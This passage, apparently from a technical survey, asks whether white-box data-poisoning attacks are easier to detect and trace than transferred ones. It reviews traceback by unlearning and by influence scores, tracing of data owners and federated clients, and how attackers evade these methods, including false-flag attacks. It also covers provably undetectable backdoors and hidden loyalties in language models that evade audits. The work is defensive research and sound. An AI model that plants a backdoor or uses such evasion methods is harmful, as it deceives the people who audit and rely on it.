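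| A model's weights | older copies of the file and a log of who replaced it | any poisoned example |
| The order of examples, or the loss | training logs and past versions of the code | any poisoned example |

In Shumailov and colleagues' ordering attack, for instance, the stored dataset is clean. An investigator would have to compare the order in which examples reached the training program with the order it requested, which is possible only if someone logged both. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first traceback system for poisoned neural networks. They exclude attacks on weights and ordering because those require extra access to the victim's training process.

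White-box attacks may look harder to trace than transferred ones if a comparison does not keep the manipulation target fixed. Attackers who overwrite weights leave no poisoned examples to trace, but this is because of what they manipulate, not what they know.

### The argument and its premises

The case for the claim has four premises:

- Exact optimisation pushes poison to extreme values, where filters find it.
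- The effect of white-box poison is concentrated in a few influential examples, which makes them easy to trace.
- Inside knowledge requires inside access, which leaves records and narrows the list of suspects.
- Transferred poison fits no single model closely, so it stands out less in the victim's.

### Whether knowledge pushes poison to extremes

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that attackers who want the most damage from the fewest points may produce points that differ sharply from clean data. Frederickson and colleagues' optimised attack points did, but they moved closer to the clean data when the researchers added a penalty for standing out. The attacker had the same knowledge in both cases.

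An attacker can also produce extreme poison without knowing much. StatP, an attack on linear regression by Jagielski and colleagues (2018), needs only a statistical summary of the clean data and the ability to query the model. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe it, the attacker draws a random point that resembles the clean data, moves its features to the edges of their permitted ranges, queries the model for a prediction and gives the point a label at the opposite extreme from that prediction. In a house-price model where size and price both run from 0 to 1, a large house might get size 1 and price 0.

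Defences that reject extreme values can catch StatP. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues appear to say the same of Jagielski and colleagues' full-knowledge attack. If so, both attacks are detectable because they maximise error without making the poisoned points resemble normal data.

Poisoned examples can also look more normal than clean ones. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. They did not optimise the zeros. During training, the model's loss was generally several orders of magnitude lower on the zeros than on the photographs, so a filter that removes examples with high loss would have kept them.

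The choice of detection method can matter far more than the attacker's knowledge. Shan and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model, to search for poisoned images. The adapted method's results differed between two attacks that require no knowledge of the model. Against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, precision (the share of flagged examples that are poison) was 98.7 percent and recall (the share of the poison that is flagged) was 96.6 percent. Both were zero against a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of eyeglasses.

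Human reviewers are poor at catching clean-label poison, regardless of who made it. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86 percent of the poison that had altered inputs and correct labels.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing how knowledge affects detection. Koh and colleagues' filter for poorly fitted examples was more effective when the attacker had misjudged how the victim would train, which counts against the claim that white-box attacks are easier to detect. Feng and colleagues' results were mixed, because the black-box version of their backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy more than the white-box version on CIFAR-100 but less on TinyImageNet.

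### Tracing poison by unlearning

Shan and colleagues start from one wrong prediction, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. They then look for the training examples responsible by discarding groups of benign ones.

The averaging model shows why this can work. With nine clean examples of 10 and one poison example of 20, the average is 11. If an investigator removes four clean examples, the average rises to about 11.7, so the poison has more effect. If the investigator removes the poison instead, the average returns to 10.

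With a neural network, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient that would make the model "forget" it, meaning give every class the same probability. Examples with similar gradients have had similar effects on the model.
2. Use these gradients to divide the examples into two clusters.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its performance on the rest of the training data.
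4. Check whether the copy still makes the wrong prediction at least as confidently. If so, discard the cluster as innocent.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and repeat until there is no innocent cluster left to discard.

The test in step 4 is

$$\ell(w^-;\, x_t, y_p) \le \ell(w;\, x_t, y_p)$$

where *x*ₜ is the input that the model got wrong, *y*ₚ is the wrong label, *w* are the original weights and *w*⁻ are the weights after forgetting the cluster. A lower loss here means more confidence in the wrong label.

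For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 0.09 before any unlearning, which corresponds to a probability of about 91 percent for the attacker's label. The loss fell to 0.02 (about 98 percent) after unlearning an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1 percent) after unlearning a poisoned one, so the two kinds of cluster were easy to tell apart.

Fine-tuning approximates retraining the model without each cluster, which would be more exact but much slower. With fine-tuning, tracing one BadNets prediction on CIFAR-10 took about 11 minutes, and tracing one in a face-recognition model with 2.6 million training images took about three and a half hours. An older method, influence functions, had not finished on ImageNet after 15 days on four graphics processors.

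The table gives averages over 1,000 wrong predictions per attack. The first three attacks use a trigger and false labels. Bullseye polytope and gradient matching use correct labels and no trigger, and the malware attack uses correct labels and a trigger.

| Attack | Data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Trojan, with an optimised trigger | faces | 99.8 | 99.9 |
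| Eyeglasses as the trigger | faces | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| Bullseye polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Malware backdoor | program files | 99.2 | 98.2 |

In the BadNets experiment, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. The method's recall of 98.9 percent means it found about 4,945 of them and missed about 55. Its precision of 99.5 percent means it also flagged about 25 clean images.

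The bullseye polytope attacker had the victim's feature extractor, whereas a BadNets attacker needs no information about the model. Bullseye polytope was slightly harder to trace, taking an average of 10.7 rounds of clustering compared with 3.2 for BadNets. The attacks also differ in their labels, triggers and amount of poison, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. Shan and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to clean-label poison being closer to ordinary data.

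Their results are more informative about attack strength. When they allowed two clean-label attacks to make larger changes to each image, the attacks succeeded more often and recall rose from 94.9 to 99.4 percent. The poison that the method missed also tended to have little effect. In the eyeglasses experiment, removing the missed images from the training set lowered the attack's success by 0.08 percent on average, compared with 1.02 percent for the same number of randomly chosen poison images.

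This supports part of the premise about influential examples, since more effective poison was easier to trace. It doesn't show that white-box poison is easier to trace than equally effective transferred poison. A transferred attack that barely works may be hard to trace, but the victim also has less reason to trace it.

The method starts from a wrong prediction, so it cannot find a backdoor that nobody has used yet. But it can help an investigator decide whether poisoning caused a particular mistake. Shan and colleagues tried it on mistakes from four evasion attacks and on ordinary mistakes by clean models, and it classified none of them as poisoning.

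### Tracing poison by influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate how strongly each training example pushed the model toward a suspicious prediction. They save the model's weights at several points during training and, at each point, compare the gradient for the training example with the gradient for the suspicious prediction. If the two gradients point the same way, training on that example also made the model more confident in the suspicious prediction.

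An earlier method, TracInCP, multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results:

$$I(z, x_t) = \sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{b}\; g_k(z) \cdot g_k(x_t)$$

Here *z* is the training example, *g*ₖ its gradient at the *k*th saved point, η*ₖ* the step size and *b* the number of examples in a batch. The product depends on the gradients' length as well as their direction. Examples that the model has learned well have short gradients, so this method underrates them. These often include poison, which tends to be easy to learn.

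Suppose the gradient for the suspicious prediction has length 1. A poison example whose gradient has length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9 with the suspicious one gets a dot-product score of 0.009. A clean example whose gradient has length 2 and a cosine of 0.05 gets a score of 0.1. The clean example scores higher even though its gradient is nearly orthogonal to the suspicious one.

Hammoudeh and Lowd fix this by dividing by both lengths:

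$$\tilde I(z, x_t) = \sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{b}\; \frac{g_k(z) \cdot g_k(x_t)}{\lVert g_k(z) \rVert\, \lVert g_k(x_t) \rVert}$$

The poison example's cosine of 0.9 now counts for far more than the clean example's 0.05. In the test with handwritten zeros, the corrected versions consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples, while none of the older methods did.

The method can also find an attack's target before anyone reports a mistake. For each prediction the defender is worried about, it scores every training example's influence and measures how far the high scores lie above the median. Most predictions have many weak influences and few strong ones, whereas a target usually has a group of very strong ones. The defender chooses how large a group to look for, and if that size is ten, an attack that uses five examples is much harder to detect.

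Once the defender has a likely target, the method removes the training examples with unusually high scores, retrains the model and repeats until the target no longer gets the attacker's label. The table shows how much data this removed.

| Attack | Poison examples | Poison removed (%) | Clean data removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 300 | 98.4 | 0.07 |
| Backdoor in image classification | 150 | 87.6 | 0.50 |
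| Optimised text poison | 50 | 99.6 | 0.02 |
| Image poison prepared on several surrogates | 50 | 65.1 | 0.02 |

The attack prepared on surrogates has the lowest figure, but this is weak evidence that transferred poison is harder to trace. The method stops as soon as the target's prediction changes, so the remaining 34.9 percent includes poison that did not have to be removed to change it. The experiments also used different data, models and amounts of poison. The method removed nearly all of the poison in the speech backdoor, whose trigger is a short burst of white noise that the attacker can choose without knowing the model.

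The attack's success on the analysed target always falls to zero because of the stopping rule, so its success on other targets is a better measure. After the researchers cleaned the data using only one target, the speech backdoor's success across all targets fell from 100 to 4.7 percent, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5 to 11.9 percent.

A test of whether transferred poison is harder to trace than white-box poison should compare attacks that do equal damage. Suppose clean examples' influence scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero. White-box poison scores 0.8, and transferred poison, which fits the victim's model less closely, scores 0.4. A cut-off of three standard deviations catches both, while a cut-off of five catches only the white-box poison. But an attacker using transferred poison might need twice as many examples to do the same damage, and a test that looks for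 groups of poisoned examples would find the larger group more easily. Poor fit could therefore make each example harder to trace without making the whole attack harder to trace.

### Tracing data owners and federated clients

Sometimes an investigator cannot look at individual examples, such as when several hospitals train a model together using a cryptographic protocol that hides each hospital's data from the others. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) traces poison to data owners in this setting. It avoids publishing a score for each example because such scores could reveal whether a particular person's record was in the data.

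Rose and colleagues calculate gradient similarity for every example, much as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, and combine the scores for each owner. A plain average would hide small amounts of poison. If ten of an owner's 1,000 examples are poison and score 0.8 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.008. An honest owner whose examples all score 0.01 would look more suspicious. They therefore combine only the scores of each owner's most relevant examples. Averaging the top ten gives the malicious owner a score of 0.8 and the honest one 0.01.

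An earlier method, Camel, uses unlearning to remove each owner's data from the model in turn and checks whether the wrong prediction disappears. This works well for a single malicious owner but can fail if the attacker controls several. Suppose an attack needs 50 poison examples and each of two malicious owners contributes 60. Removing either owner's data leaves 60 poison examples, which are still enough for the attack, so both owners appear innocent. Rose and colleagues also show this failure in an idealised setting where the unlearning is exact, so better unlearning would not solve the problem.

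*UTrace* reports that its traceback method handles attacks split among several data owners and was effective against ten attacks on image, text and malware data. It assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the training algorithm, the traceback method and the data of the owners the attacker controls. This is a sensible choice for a stress test, but it does not show how a less informed attacker would fare.

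Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present what they call the first traceback method for federated learning. They argue that defences applied during training often have limited effect when clients hold very different data or when many clients are malicious. Both conditions make it harder for the server to tell malicious updates from honest ones, so being able to investigate later is useful.

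The comparison between white-box and transferred attacks matters less for federated clients, which receive the current weights and so do not usually need a surrogate for the shared model.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a filter works can keep the poison just within its limits, whereas one who overestimates the cut-off may lose every poisoned point, as in the 100-point example. Knowing the defence can therefore make a white-box attack harder to detect than a transferred one.

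Evading traceback seems harder. Shan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters and the traceback method. Some made their poison's gradients more like those of clean data. With the Trojan attack on faces, this lowered the method's precision only from 99.5 to 95.9 percent and its recall from 98.9 to 96.7 percent, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99.5 to 28.3 percent. Moving the poison any closer to clean data made the attack fail.

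Other attackers added extra examples to blur the boundary between poison and clean data. With 10,000 such examples, precision on the Trojan attack fell from 99.8 to 94.1 percent, and the attack's success fell from 99.8 to 21.0 percent. This drop in precision is 5.7 points, although the paper's summary reports that every countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4 percent. In both tests, the attacker gave up most of the attack's success for a small gain in stealth.

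In an experiment on images, Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an attacker who tried to keep the poison's influence scores low. The exact scores depend on the whole course of training and are impractical to calculate in advance, so the attacker estimated them on surrogate models. This weakened traceback modestly. The score for ranking training examples fell from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 means that all the poison ranks above all the clean data. The target's average position in the list of suspicious predictions slipped from 1.16 to 1.28, where 1 is the top.

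The attack's success rate also fell, from 77.9 to 64.3 percent, but the researchers attributed this to limited computer memory, which forced them to use less poison and fewer saved models. Another attacker might have more memory. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that their method will fail if an attacker can change the target's label using examples that seem no more influential than clean ones. They leave open whether this is possible for a given model and dataset, which they say is an empirical question.

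These experiments show that investigators can trace some very well-informed attackers. To show that such attackers are easier to trace than less-informed ones, the researchers would also have had to run the same attacks with less knowledge and adjust them to do the same damage.

### Access records, suspects and false accusations

Attackers leave records when they use the victim's systems, regardless of how much they know about the model. An attacker may learn a model's architecture from a published paper and download its training data from a public collection without leaving any record at the victim's company. An employee with permission to edit the training set may know nothing about the model but still leave a log entry whenever they change a file.

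Inside knowledge narrows the list of suspects only if the investigator can recognise it from the attack. Suppose 12 employees can read a shop's training code and 4,000 customers can submit reviews. If the poison could only have come from someone who had read the code, there are 12 suspects. But a powerful attack does not prove inside knowledge, since some of Demontis and colleagues' surrogate attacks did more damage than the white-box ones. An employee could also submit poison through a customer account, which would leave the investigator with 4,000 suspects.

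An investigator might learn something about what the attacker knew by testing whether the poison works much better on the victim's exact model than on similar ones. The traceback methods described above do not run this test. They return a list of examples or owners, which does not indicate the attacker's knowledge.

To trace poisoned examples to a culprit, an investigator needs records of where the examples came from. Shan and colleagues say that these records must be accurate and hard to tamper with, and that a person should confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision. Even accurate records may identify only a supplier or a device. For example, if an attacker has taken over a company's sensors, traceback leads to the sensors, and the company still has to find out who controlled them.

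Small error rates can also lead to false accusations. The 25 innocent images in the BadNets example could have come from 25 different suppliers. An investigator who accused everyone with a flagged image would accuse all of them, so it would be better to count each supplier's flagged images and examine the rest of their data.

An attacker may deliberately cause a false accusation. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker designs an input so that the traceback system wrongly identifies an innocent data provider as the source. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report wrong predictions are honest, but note that a dishonest one could try to incriminate a data owner.

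The scores themselves may be open to manipulation. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) use "data attribution" in a different sense, to mean measuring how much each participant's data contributed to a model. Organisations can use such scores to divide payments or decide whose data to keep. The researchers found that a single participant could greatly increase its own score without reducing the model's accuracy, while most honest participants' scores fell.

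A high score earns credit in this setting but attracts suspicion in traceback, so the study does not show that a poisoner could lower its traceback score or raise someone else's. It does show that an investigator cannot assume a participant's score has not been manipulated just because the shared model still performs well. Gao and colleagues warn that organisations relying on manipulated scores could misidentify harmful participants.

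### What the investigator can see

How easily an investigator can find poison also depends on the investigator's own access, which may be very different from the attacker's. A black-box attacker who edits a public web page may be easy to trace if the developer has saved every page it collected and the editing history is public. A white-box attacker may be very hard to catch if the investigator is a customer who can only query the finished model. Shan and colleagues' method requires the model, the full training data, the training procedure and the wrong prediction, so an outside auditor usually could not run it.

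Privacy rules can restrict even the organisation that trained the model. Rose and colleagues point out that data owners may be unavailable after training, or may have been legally required to delete their records. Their system stores compressed gradients during training so an investigator can later calculate scores without the original data. A company that had not saved these gradients could not use this method after an attack, regardless of what the attacker knew.

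An investigator who has already confirmed some poison has a considerable advantage. Given a small set of examples an expert had verified as clean or poisoned, *SAGE*'s method found at least 480 of 500 poison images in every CIFAR-10 test of three clean-label attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2 percent of the training data. Verification has to be careful, however. *SAGE* cites evidence that five defences that rely on a supposedly clean set performed very badly when less than 1 percent of that set was poison.

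Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no test of the finished model can find in a practical amount of time. Their general result covers investigators who can only query the model, and it assumes that secure digital signatures exist. For certain simple models built from random features, they prove under a different cryptographic assumption that the backdoor stays hidden even from an investigator who has the complete model and its training data.

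This is strong evidence against the claim in its general form, because the attacker controls the whole training process and still cannot be detected. But the proofs concern tests on the model and, in the stronger case, its training data, so they do not rule out finding a record of the tampering in the training code or logs. The stronger result also covers only particular kinds of model, so it does not show that every large neural network could contain a backdoor of this sort.

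Two studies from 2026 suggest that limited access is also a problem in practice. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors who can only query a language model may miss a narrow hidden loyalty. *Phantom Transfer* reports that defences applied to the training data can fail to stop a poisoning attack.

### When the claim holds

The table applies the claim to specific conditions. Conclusions marked "Reasoning" follow from the argument above, but no experiment cited here has measured them.

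| Condition | Is the white-box attack easier to detect, trace or attribute? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The white-box attacker ignores detection, the transferred poison stays close to clean data, and the defender filters outliers | Yes, easier to detect | Frederickson and colleagues' outlier scores; reasoning |
| White-box poison has more effect per example than transferred poison | Probably easier to trace | recall rose with attack strength in Shan and colleagues' tests; reasoning |
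| The white-box attacker used a logged inside account, and the transferred attacker used only public sources | Probably easier to attribute, if the logs are intact | reasoning |
| Inside knowledge came from published documents | No advantage for attribution | reasoning |
| Both attackers need the same damage from the same number of points | No, the transferred attack may need larger changes | the cosine example, for small changes |
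| The white-box attacker knows the filter's limits and the other attacker has to guess | No, harder to detect | the 100-point example |
| The less informed attacker uses extreme values, as in StatP | No, a filter can catch the less informed attack too | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
| The attacker controls training and the investigator can only query the finished model | No, detection may be impossible in practice | Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, under its assumptions |
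| The same attack runs with and without inside knowledge, does equal damage, and an investigator then traces it | Untested in the traceback experiments above | Shan and colleagues and Hammoudeh and Lowd compare types of attack; Rose and colleagues assume full knowledge |
| The attacker changes the order of the examples or the loss | Untested in the traceback experiments above | Shan and colleagues exclude attackers with access to the training process |
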